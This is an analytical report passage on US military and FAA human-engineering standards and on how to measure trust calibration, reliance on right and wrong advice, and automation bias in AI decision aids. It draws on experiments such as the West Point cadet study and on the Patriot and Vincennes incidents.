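The Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (1999), revision F of MIL-STD-1472, has one clause on automation, 4.12, which shares a page with five other general requirements. According to the foreword, the department only corrected errors in the section on user-computer interfaces. It kept that section basic to avoid limiting software design and left further detail to handbooks and style guides.

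Revision F did contain a strong general rule on workload. Clause 4.1, reproduced in the catalogue entry *MIL STD- Human Engineering* (1999), provides that the workload, accuracy, time constraints and mental processing a design demands "shall not exceed operator capabilities". This rule is more useful for a decision aid than most of the detailed clauses because, together with a task analysis, it would give a tester grounds to reject a queue of sixty entries an hour.

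Revision G followed in January 2012 and had grown from 219 pages to 381, according to *MIL STD- Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (2012). Its statement of purpose also changed, from achieving mission success by integrating people into the system to optimising system performance while treating human capabilities and limitations as part of the "total system design trade space", the set of options that engineers weigh against one another. The new wording helps human factors specialists argue for being included in design reviews, but it imposes no requirement on the product.

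The software section grew from 11 main headings in revision F to 32 by revision H, and it now includes detail on web portals, chat and maps. According to revision F's foreword, the department would consider citing a national standard for software interfaces once one existed. Revision H cites one, ANSI/HFES 200, for help functions and graphical interfaces. Automation is one of the new headings in the software section, but it contains only the cross-reference.

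More than twelve years separated revisions F and G of MIL-STD-1472, and more than eight separated G and H. Revision H predates the staff tools built on large language models. The standard is revised too slowly to address the weaknesses of particular models, so any clause on AI would have to hold for whichever model the software was running.

### The FAA's chapter on automation

The department had material to borrow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, devoted a chapter of its Human Factors Design Standard to automation years before revisions G and H. The 2003 edition's chapter, *Automation*, has separate sections on trust, monitoring, false alarms and decision aids. It cites research for its rules and, like the military standard, distinguishes "shall" from "should".

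The section on trust opens with a "should" provision, "Increasing user trust in automation", under which automation should be reliable and predictable, robust in varied circumstances, familiar in its terms and procedures, and useful. A tester could check reliability, predictability and robustness by running the launcher aid on images from open country and from towns, by day and at night, and comparing its error rates with a limit. But a language model that writes in correct staff-college style will seem familiar to a planning officer however often it is wrong, so a supplier could follow the advice on familiarity and raise trust without raising reliability.

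The FAA's discussion beneath the provision is better than the provision itself. The FAA observes that higher trust is not always better, because users may overlook automation errors, and that users find it harder to regain trust after a failure than to develop it initially. These remarks describe over-trust and the officer's reaction to the crane, but they are commentary, so a contractor could ignore them without breaking a rule.

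Two of the binding rules on testing would help a buyer more. One requires new automation to be tested before implementation, in a realistic operational environment with representative users, to ensure that it does not compromise their performance or increase their workload. This specifies the setting, the participants and a comparison with how people worked before. Once a program had chosen its measures and decided how large a difference would count, it could verify the requirement by having officers work through the same night's images with and without the aid. The other rule requires testing in the automation's failure modes as well as in normal operation. A confident misidentification fits more easily under "failure modes of the automation" than under the "degraded modes" of MIL-STD-46855A, the process standard, but a careful buyer would still name it in the contract.

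Elsewhere the chapter runs into familiar difficulties:

- Automated systems should give users a way to check the information that goes into them. Inspection can show whether the officer can open the source image and see its date. The FAA also wants users to be able to tell bad input from a faulty algorithm, and only a trial with deliberately planted faults would show whether they can.
- Designers shall automate a function only if doing so improves system performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance. Taken literally, this would rule out the launcher aid, because software that searches images necessarily reduces the officer's involvement in searching. A buyer would have to say which kinds of involvement to protect.
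- Users shall have an active role through "relevant and meaningful tasks". Approving detections is certainly active. Nobody could verify that it was meaningful without first deciding what the word requires, as with "appropriate" judgment.
- Automation should avoid extreme workload, whether high or low. This would cover both the flood of sixty entries an hour and the dull run of forty correct detections, if the contract set a limit at each end.

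The FAA also wants users to be able to override automation, except when they do not have enough time to decide. A ship's defence against missiles might qualify for this exception. It is harder to justify for a decision aid, since by definition a person decides, but a program could misuse the exception by setting a pace that leaves the person no time.

### MITRE's requirements for calibrated trust

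MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, went further than the FAA by treating calibrated trust as something to write requirements for. In *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) observed that developers of operational systems rarely used the plentiful advice on teaming people with machines. They distilled the research into general requirements under ten themes, including predictability and the design process.

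Under the calibrated trust requirements, technology should help operators understand when and how much to trust it in context, including when it needs closer oversight and when its performance has become unacceptable. To do this, it should present its information sources, their credibility or uncertainty, and the limits of its own effectiveness. The requirements fall under three headings: promoting understanding of the automation, preventing under- and over-reliance, and clarifying information sources.

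A tester could verify much of this without involving users. Inspection would show whether each detection links to its source image. To check whether the screen shows the limits of the aid's effectiveness, the tester could compare it with test data. If the aid is right 60 per cent of the time among buildings at night, a screen that shows only its overall accuracy would fail. The nearest equivalents in section 5.17 of revision H are the built-in help on "system capabilities" and the ambiguous clause on display accuracy.

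Displaying this information does not ensure that anyone uses it. An officer with a minute for each entry may never look at the accuracy figure, so verifying the heading on over-reliance requires observing how users respond to right and wrong advice. Psychologists have developed several measures for this. No interface will stop officers from ever accepting a false detection, so a contract needs to replace "prevent" with a maximum rate at which they do so.

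Another theme, exploring the solution space, suits the planning tool. Automation should rapidly generate several distinct courses of action and help people compare their consequences. A tester can count the options and time how quickly they appear, but somebody has to judge whether they are distinct. This requirement has a gap too, because if the tool overlooked the report about the bridge, all three of its proposed plans might cross the river there, and the officer would be comparing plans that share the same mistake.

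McDermott and colleagues intended programs to tailor the general requirements to each system rather than copy them straight into a contract. Their method is to interview at least three to five people who work in each role, for about 90 minutes each, then analyse the notes and write requirements for the particular system. Before interviewing Army battalion staff about an automated tool for planning and running missions, they selected the six themes that best fitted the tool. For the launcher aid, interviews might reveal that experienced analysts always look for tyre tracks or earlier images before they believe a detection. "Shed light on information sources" could then become a requirement to show the latest earlier image beside each detection, which a tester can verify in a few minutes. The cost is modest, but the work needs a specialist, and the guide is written for human factors professionals.

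### Tailoring and what binds a contractor

None of these documents is binding on its own. The FAA wrote its chapter for a different agency's systems, and the MITRE guide states that it is not an official government position. MIL-STD-1472, like MIL-STD-46855A, binds a supplier only if the contract cites it, and then only in the cited revision and for the clauses that say "shall". The citation can be indirect. If the statement of work invokes MIL-STD-46855A, the contractor's preliminary design must comply with the "applicable criteria" of MIL-STD-1472, and the parties may disagree about which criteria apply.

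Buyers settle such questions in advance by *tailoring*, which means selecting, changing or deleting clauses of a standard for a particular contract. Some tailoring just removes irrelevant clauses. For example, Revision F has criteria for ladders, vehicle seats and cargo handling, and a buyer of a planning tool has no reason to pay for proof that it complies with them.

Under clause 4.2 of revision F, buyers choose among off-the-shelf products by how closely each conforms to the standard, and redesigning one requires the buyer's approval. For two planning tools built on commercial language models, conformity would mostly depend on menus, fonts and response times. A buyer could therefore choose the tool with the tidier menus even if the other was much better at showing which reports it had left out.

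Tailoring can also make the standard stricter. For the launcher aid, a buyer could change "should" to "shall" in the clause on conditions that contribute to human error. The buyer could also specify that "display accuracy" includes the share of correct detections in similar conditions, and exempt the target-type field from the rule that operators can accept a default with one keystroke. These are small edits, but somebody on the program has to know enough about automation bias to propose them, and the supplier may charge for the extra work.

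Deleting a clause is easier than adding one. A manager under pressure to field an aid quickly may delete a clause whose purpose nobody on the team remembers, such as the requirement to group all the displays an activity needs. Testers then judge the product against the tailored contract, so it can pass without meeting the deleted requirement.

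## Trust calibration as a design requirement

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) advises designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and the MITRE guide's requirements have the same aim. A contract requirement that "users shall trust the aid" would be harmful, because a supplier could meet it with a polished interface even if the software was unreliable. Buyers can enforce a requirement for appropriate trust only if testers can tell when trust is appropriate.

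### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They use three properties to describe how well that attitude fits an aid:

- *Calibration*, introduced earlier, is the match between trust and capability. Over-trust leads people to misuse an aid, and distrust leads them to neglect a useful one.
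- *Resolution* is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If resolution is poor, a large change in what the aid can do produces only a small change in trust.
- *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to one part of the aid or one moment of its use. Trust has high functional specificity if it differs between the aid's functions, and high temporal specificity if it follows changes in the situation.

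Suppose an officer estimates the launcher aid's accuracy at 78 per cent in open country by day and 72 per cent among buildings at night, when the true figures are 90 and 60. If both settings are equally common, the officer's average estimate matches the aid's average accuracy of 75 per cent. But the resolution is poor, since the estimates differ by only 6 points while the true accuracy differs by 30. This officer will probably waste time checking good detections in open country and accept bad ones among buildings.

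The Patriot air defence system is a weapon rather than a decision aid, but its use in Iraq in 2003, described in *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), is a good example of poor functional specificity. Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system. Its success against missiles was poor evidence that it could recognise friendly aircraft. Before the war, testers had used tens of live aircraft passes and hundreds of simulated flight paths, while the war involved tens of thousands of friendly sorties.

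An officer's estimate of an aid's accuracy is a belief, whereas Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs. The belief is more useful in a contract because a tester can compare it with the aid's measured accuracy. A contract could require users' estimates, after training, to fall within ten percentage points of measured accuracy in each named condition. The supplier could work towards this through the display and the training material.

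However, good estimates would not guarantee good decisions. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and lack of time among the factors that affect reliance independently of trust.

### Trust questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the research, the most common questionnaire is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, seven about trust and five about distrust, which users rate from 1 to 7. Its creators regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, so the standard scoring method is to reverse the distrust ratings and add up all 12.

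Later evidence contradicts that assumption. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) found that trust and distrust were separate factors in 503 questionnaires from six Army experiments, in which participants looked for targets with an autonomous agent's help. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) reached the same conclusion with 1,485 participants who observed both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI.

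The single total can therefore hide where the aid fails, which is what a tester most wants to know. Suppose one officer has no strong opinion and rates every statement 4, for a total of 48 out of 84. Another finds the aid dependable in open country but alarming in towns, and rates every statement 6, for a total of 52 after reversal. The two totals are close, even though only the second officer has noticed the problem in towns.

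Defense testers also have a shorter scale, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon. Four of its nine statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as consistency. The statements on understanding come closer to measuring calibration, but they record only what users think they understand. An officer who had never heard about the aid's trouble with buildings at night could honestly give all four the top rating.

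*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) tested whether TOAST scores predict behaviour. Its 294 online participants sorted live cartridges from empty casings and could leave the sorting to an automated helper, which was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. In the final phase, participants chose whether to hand over four items at a time, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for each mistake. TOAST scores reflected the helper's accuracy, falling after the first phase among participants with the poor helper and holding steady among those with the good one. But the final scores did not correlate with how far participants switched to manual sorting as the penalties rose (r = −0.03).

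The experiment was limited because participants earned two dollars at most and had to choose before seeing the items, so they could not judge individual pieces of advice. An officer who can see the image might act more in line with the trust they report. Still, the result is a good reason not to accept a TOAST score as a substitute for observing reliance.

### What raises officers' trust

The best experimental evidence on what makes American officers say they trust military AI comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). In October 2023, Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge invented cases whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate each feature's effect separately. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated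 their trust in it on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range of 0 to 1.

Officers' average trust rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.70 for maximum precision. They also trusted the technology more when a human and machine shared control (0.68 on average) than when the system was fully autonomous (0.59). Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of casualties, 0.31 lower than at the lowest level after Lushenko accounted for the other features. Trust did not clearly differ by whether the technology was ground-based, airborne or in space, or by which other countries had adopted it.

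These officers did not trust AI indiscriminately, which is encouraging. But international regulation raised their trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation, nearly as much as moving from moderate to maximum precision did. Regulation may be a good reason to support adopting a system, but it does not make a detection on the screen more likely to be right. The officers were also rating hypothetical systems whose precision and casualties they already knew. Lushenko gave them no advice to accept or reject, whereas a later experiment at West Point recorded cadets' decisions about targets.

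### Why a high trust score is not a pass

Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, wants Congress to make an "operator trust assessment" a formal milestone before AI systems enter production. Plummer argues that programs now pass most reviews without meaningful input from operators, and that troops will not use a system they do not trust. Some of Plummer's proposed questions are good, such as whether the system works on a poor network, whether it reduces mental effort and whether it fails gracefully.

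The proposal's weakness is that it would let programs advance on "demonstrated operator confidence", and operators can be confident in a bad aid. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, and such a milestone would strengthen that interest. Where the launcher aid is often wrong, as it is among buildings at night, a high trust score is a warning sign. A low score is a reason to find out whether the aid is at fault or users have misjudged it. Interpreting either score requires knowing the aid's accuracy in the same conditions.

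Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioural measures to see whether people act as though they trust the system. For a decision aid, the most informative behaviour is how users respond to correct and incorrect advice.

### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

Suppose officers in a test review 200 recommendations from the launcher aid. The testers know that 160 are right and 40 are wrong.

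| | Officers accept | Officers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Advice is wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The officers accept 24 of the aid's 40 wrong recommendations, or 60 per cent. A program manager who looked only at overall rates might miss this and conclude that the officers' trust is slightly high but reasonable, because they accept 174 of all 200 recommendations, or 87 per cent, and the aid is 80 per cent reliable.

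The officers add little to the aid's accuracy. If rejecting right advice always produces a wrong answer and rejecting wrong advice always produces a right one, the team is right in 150 + 16 = 166 cases, or 83 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the aid alone. The second assumption is generous, because an officer who rejects the label "rocket launcher" for a crane might replace it with "fuel truck". If only half the rejections of wrong advice led to the right answer, the team would be right in 158 cases, or 79 per cent, which is worse than the aid alone.

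Matching the acceptance rate to the aid's reliability would not help. Officers who accepted 80 per cent of recommendations at random would accept 128 right ones and reject 8 wrong ones, for a score of 68 per cent. Officers who accepted 158 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones would have the same 87 per cent acceptance rate as the officers in the table but would score 91 per cent. The difference would come from their ability to tell good advice from bad, which the overall acceptance rate does not measure.

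A requirement on reliance therefore needs two limits, one on the share of wrong advice that users accept and one on the share of right advice that they reject. With only the first limit, officers could pass by rejecting everything. In the table, officers accepted 60 per cent of the wrong advice and rejected about 6 per cent of the right advice. The limits need not be equal, since approving a strike on a crane and missing a launcher have different consequences, and commanders are better placed than the supplier to weigh them.

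Small tests give imprecise estimates. With 40 wrong recommendations, an observed rate of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 45 to 74 per cent, and the range is wider if a few officers supplied most of the decisions. If the aid is highly reliable, testers need many cases to collect enough natural errors, unless they add some deliberately. The table also leaves out how officers reached their decisions. An officer who accepts wrong advice after opening every earlier image has a different problem from one who opened none of them, so the software should log which sources the user opened.

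### Confidence scores

A supplier who has to meet such limits can change the aid's accuracy, the training or the display. The department's responsible-AI tenet on "warfighter trust", as Mezzacappa (2025) summarises it, calls for education and training, and for a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics and user feedback.

A confidence figure is accurate if the aid is right about as often as the figure implies. For example, about 87 in 100 detections labelled "87 per cent" should be launchers. A tester can check this in each setting by grouping detections by their stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right.

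Accuracy of this kind isn't enough to make the figure useful. In the example of 200 cases, an aid could put "80 per cent" on every recommendation and be perfectly accurate, but the label wouldn't help an officer find the 40 errors. Now suppose the aid labels 140 recommendations "95 per cent", of which 133 are right, and 60 recommendations "45 per cent", of which 27 are right. Its overall accuracy is the same, but an officer with time to check only 60 recommendations could check the second group and find 33 of the 40 errors. A contract should therefore require the scores to separate correct recommendations from incorrect ones, as well as to be right on average.

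Older experiments reviewed by Lee and See suggest that people can use information about reliability. In one, a display coded each source's reliability by brightness, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. In another, pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention more appropriately between the predictions and the raw data. Training that covered how reliability varied between situations also improved air traffic controllers' trust in their decision aids.

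Other display features can raise trust without indicating accuracy. Lee and See cite a target-cueing study in which more realistic images increased both trust and reliance on the cues, and another study in which pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly when it included detailed pictures. For the launcher aid, a sharp close-up beside the label might therefore make officers more willing to accept a false detection. An earlier image of the same site is safer because it gives them independent evidence.

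### Explanations and displays of reasoning

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations correct misplaced trust. An officer who knows why the aid marked a truck should be able to spot a bad reason, but Razin and Alexander describe research in which people formed a general impression of whether to trust the AI instead of examining each explanation critically. The mere presence of an explanation can reassure users, even if it conveys nothing true. Explanations can also increase workload, which leads operators to rely on the system because they have no capacity left to question it.

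The Army Research Laboratory obtained more hopeful results in the 2010s. Jessie Chen and colleagues there developed a model called situation awareness-based agent transparency, which divides the information an automated agent can display into three levels. The first covers the agent's goals, status and proposed actions, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions and their uncertainty.

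In one experiment based on the model, participants directed a group of uncrewed vehicles with an agent that proposed a preferred plan and a backup. The preferred plan was sometimes the wrong choice. When the display included more of the three levels, participants more often accepted the preferred plan when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, without taking longer or reporting more workload. Both rows of the reliance table improved, which is better evidence than a rise in trust scores would have been.

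In another Army experiment, participants guided a convoy with help from a route-planning agent. They were less likely to accept bad suggestions when the agent explained some of its reasoning, but adding details that were open to interpretation cancelled the benefit. Wright and colleagues later re-analysed data from a transparency experiment and concluded that scoring trust and distrust separately gave insights that a single total did not.

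The agents in these experiments were simulated, so the researchers could ensure that the displayed reasons fitted the recommendation. A language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced its answer. A buyer should therefore test explanations on users by comparing the reliance table with and without them. Razin and Alexander suggest that operators mainly need to know what a system can do and when to expect it to work, with less detail about its inner workings. For the launcher aid, the warning "often mistakes cranes for launchers in towns" would probably be more useful than a coloured map of the pixels that influenced the algorithm.

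### User feedback and cues during use

The tenet also lists user feedback, which can distort trust. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had participants review a simulated object-detection system. Some corrected the boxes it drew around objects, while others only marked whether it was right. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, although its accuracy was the same. Participants in every condition also wrongly thought that it got worse over time.

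The launcher aid performs the same kind of task. If officers have to redraw the outline of every false detection, the developer will get better training data, but the officers may start to reject good advice. A running count of how many recent detections were correct might fix their impression of the aid's accuracy, though Honeycutt and colleagues' experiments do not show that it would.

Another approach is to monitor trust while people work and intervene when it seems misplaced. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot built to do this for hiring, financial and legal tasks. It keeps running estimates, between 0 and 1, of the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness. The trust estimate depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers, and less on the user's ratings. The trustworthiness estimate depends on evidence such as failures and detected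 flaws. When the difference between the two exceeds a threshold, the user sees a warning and the software sends the language model a further instruction, for example to correct its answer.

Ding and colleagues logged 144 steps in 15 sessions. In all six cases where the system responded to over-trust with a correction, the gap between the user's estimated trust and the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness narrowed. This evidence is promising but weak, because the gap can narrow either when the user becomes more careful or when the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness rises, and the study did not test whether users made better decisions. An observer also had to enter the evidence about trustworthiness by hand. An officer on a night shift would have no such observer, and if the software could reliably detect its own mistakes, a warning would be less necessary.

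A simpler version could rely on behaviour alone. If an officer had approved 20 detections among buildings in two seconds each, the software could open the earlier images automatically for the next one. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for a NATO research meeting, Chiou and Lee argue for measuring this kind of quality, which they call responsivity. It is how well a machine anticipates what people need and responds usefully in varied situations. They think giving people information to calibrate their trust will not be enough in complex tasks. With Pentagon funding, they were developing a scoring guide that includes whether a machine detects when its user has missed a signal. A contract could not safely depend on the guide until they have tested it on users.

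### Language models

Calibration is harder with staff tools built on language models, because their reliability varies from question to question. The launcher aid does one job, so a tester can measure its accuracy in a handful of settings and display the figures on screen. A planning officer might ask a language model to summarise a report, estimate a convoy's fuel needs and compare three river crossings within ten minutes. The model could be excellent at the summary and poor at the estimate, yet write both in equally fluent prose. To calibrate trust in the model, the officer would need to judge its reliability separately for each type of question (high functional specificity), but has few examples of each to learn from.

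A general benchmark score is little help in calibrating trust. The CRiDiT chatbot's estimate of its own trustworthiness started from such a score, and Ding and colleagues identified this as a flaw because the score was not evidence about the task at hand. A buyer would do better to test the tool on the types of questions staff ask and report the results for each type.

The reliance table is also harder to fill in. A summary may contain 30 correct statements and still be wrong for planning purposes because it omits the report about the bridge. An officer who accepts that summary has accepted wrong advice. Testers would have to treat the whole summary or plan as one piece of advice and decide in advance which omissions make it unacceptable.

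In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues studied a checklist that could help with those definitions. It adapts the US intelligence community's standards for analysts' work to the design and evaluation of AI systems. Analysts already have to describe their sources and express their uncertainty, and a buyer could reasonably expect the same of a planning tool. But the checklist covers only the tool, so the program would still have to observe what officers do with its output.

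People's trust may also fail to keep pace with the rapid model updates that the January 2026 AI strategy calls for. Lee and See describe trust as having inertia. A fault affects trust most at once, and the rest of the effect fades gradually. People who first meet an unreliable aid continue to trust it less after it improves. In Porter and Fealing's experiment, participants settled into a stable pattern of reliance after about 15 trials on average, and 43 per cent kept the same pattern throughout. If planning officers form habits as quickly, many will apply what they learned about the old model to the new one. An officer who has learned to check the old model's arithmetic may keep doing so after an update fixes it, while overlooking a new tendency to drop reports from the summary.

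Razin and Alexander conclude that testers must reassess AI systems repeatedly, including after fielding. A supplier can do part of this overnight by running a new model on a fixed set of staff questions and comparing its errors with the previous version's. Tests with officers take far longer, and a program could not repeat them for every update. A contract could instead require retesting with officers whenever the model's error rate on any type of question changes by more than an agreed amount. It could also require the supplier to tell users which kinds of error have become more or less common.

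## Automation bias and how it could be tested

The reliance table counts the wrong recommendations that officers accept, but it does not show why they accept them. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call it weak automation bias when users follow an aid without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach, and strong automation bias when they know of the evidence and still follow the aid. Software that opened the earlier images automatically would help officers who had not looked at them, but not those who had looked and still deferred to the aid.

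### How over-reliance develops

Over-reliance often starts as a sensible way to save effort. On the first few nights with the launcher aid, the officer checks every detection against the earlier images. Checking takes minutes and nearly always confirms the label, so the officer does less of it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this as a loss of vigilance towards both the automated system and the task it performs.

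People then begin to rely on the label instead of the evidence. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. It links automation bias to people's tendency to minimise mental effort and to anchoring, the influence of whatever information a person sees first. An officer who reads "rocket launcher" before studying the picture may mistake the crane's boom for a launch rail.

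People are more likely to trust an aid unduly when it is harder to check, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Romeo and Conti cite. Military AI can make checking harder by design. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes it as meant to take over technical detail so that people can concentrate on larger choices, such as complying with humanitarian law. But details such as tyre tracks or a half-built wall would often expose a wrong label.

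More errors can get through when an aid becomes more reliable. The aid makes fewer errors, but its users also have less reason to keep checking, so the number that get through depends on which effect is larger. Suppose an aid gets 100 of 1,000 detections wrong and officers miss 20 per cent of those errors, or 20. An improved version gets only 50 wrong, but the officers have relaxed and now miss 60 per cent, or 30. Officers can't miss more errors than the aid makes, so if a third version made only ten, at most ten could get through, even if nobody checked.

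People sometimes accept wrong advice because it matches what they already believe, which has little to do with deference to machines. In one study in the review, participants were more inclined to follow an algorithm's low score and end a teacher's contract if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name, because the advice then matched a stereotype. An officer who expects launchers in a particular town might likewise be more inclined to accept a decision aid's wrong report of launchers there.

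### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested automation bias in 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten rounds with either ten or seven seconds to answer. In most of these, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the cadet could keep the original answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

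Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. They analysed errors in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to verify the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The researchers conclude that the cadets are better calibrated and suggest that the cadets' training helps, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

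Both error rates are misleadingly low because their denominators seem to include trials in which the AI's advice was right, where nobody could have followed wrong advice. The cadets' 3.9 per cent is 20 out of 516 trials, and 516 appears to be the number of easy rounds with any AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, close to the 1,592 trials in the published results. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. By this estimate, cadets still followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but about one time in 12 rather than one in 26.

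The 45 per cent figure has a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues seem to count people as following the AI only if they switched answers, so someone who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as rejecting correct advice. The totals support this reading. If half of the recommendations were right, cadets received about 258 correct ones and "rejected" 229, or 89 per cent. If all of those were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89 per cent of these trials, yet they had answered 77 per cent of the practice rounds correctly. The experiment therefore does not establish that the two groups were equally averse to good advice, or that either group rejected good advice more often than it accepted bad advice.

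The groups also differed in skill. The public got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from an aid that the researchers describe as extensively tested, and they have little judgment of their own to set aside. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice answers are a rough measure of skill.

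The difference in skill may also have made the gap look smaller. Wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right, and the public gave fewer right first answers. If both groups were as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one in roughly 10 per cent of the trials where they could have, and the public did so in roughly 35 per cent.

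The evidence that training produced the difference is weak. Nobody assigned training at random, and the public answered three years earlier, before chatbots became common. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the adjusted analysis neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Cadets also switched less than the public after advice from a human analyst, so they may have been more confident in their own answers. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, and it was a reasonable response to the description, but the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right.

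The experiment probably understates how often officers would follow a real aid's mistakes, because every participant had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas the launcher aid shows its label first. Participants also could not make omission errors, as Kahn and colleagues point out, because the aid never failed to report something it should have.

The comparison group came from a larger survey, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least AI background switched to the AI's answer 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices and over-reliance among people who know a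 little but overestimate their knowledge.

Their main measure does not fully support that interpretation, because it counts switches to right and wrong answers equally. The curve shows how willing people were to take advice. A further analysis separates the two kinds of switch for people who had done badly during practice. As AI background increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people decide when to accept its advice, although the survey compared different people and did not train anyone. If the curve does reflect over-reliance, a short introductory course on AI could leave an officer more prone to automation bias than no course.

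### Patriot and Vincennes

Doctrine and training can make whole crews prone to one kind of error. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, two air-defence systems with very similar functions. Operators of either system can identify radar tracks by hand, let the software identify threats but decide themselves whether to fire, or let the software fire unless someone stops it. In the second mode, the software works as a decision aid.

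Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgment, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged operators to trust it. In some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator made a commission error by confirming an engagement against a track that the software had misidentified. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found fault with Patriot's displays, software and operating protocols.

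Adding human approval did not solve the problem. According to Breaking Defense, after the loss of the British Tornado the Army introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control, but a Patriot battery then shot down the Navy F/A-18. In a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS, John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience with Patriot, attributed the two losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

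The Navy favoured human judgement over automation, and several sailors take part in identifying each track even when Aegis could do so automatically. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing.

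Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call this algorithm aversion, but the crew could have rejected the correct information only if they had noticed it, and in the CSET account they did not seem to recognise it. A clearer display might have helped a crew that misread the screen, but a crew that distrusted the system would have needed convincing that it was reliable.

CSET's case about Navy doctrine also rests partly on a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so the manual is weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned. It favours human judgment over the machine's, warning that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction. But it can still favour shooting, because it tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact has not given the correct reply.

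*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the military bought the software. It does not deny human error, but it treats choices by procurement officials and contractors as central to both accidents. The two explanations are compatible, since developers decide what a crew sees and doctrine influences what the crew does with that information. If *Machine Failing* is right, better training would not have fixed the whole problem, and the rest should have been fixed during development, when MIL-STD-46855A calls for experiments with users.

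### What reduces automation bias

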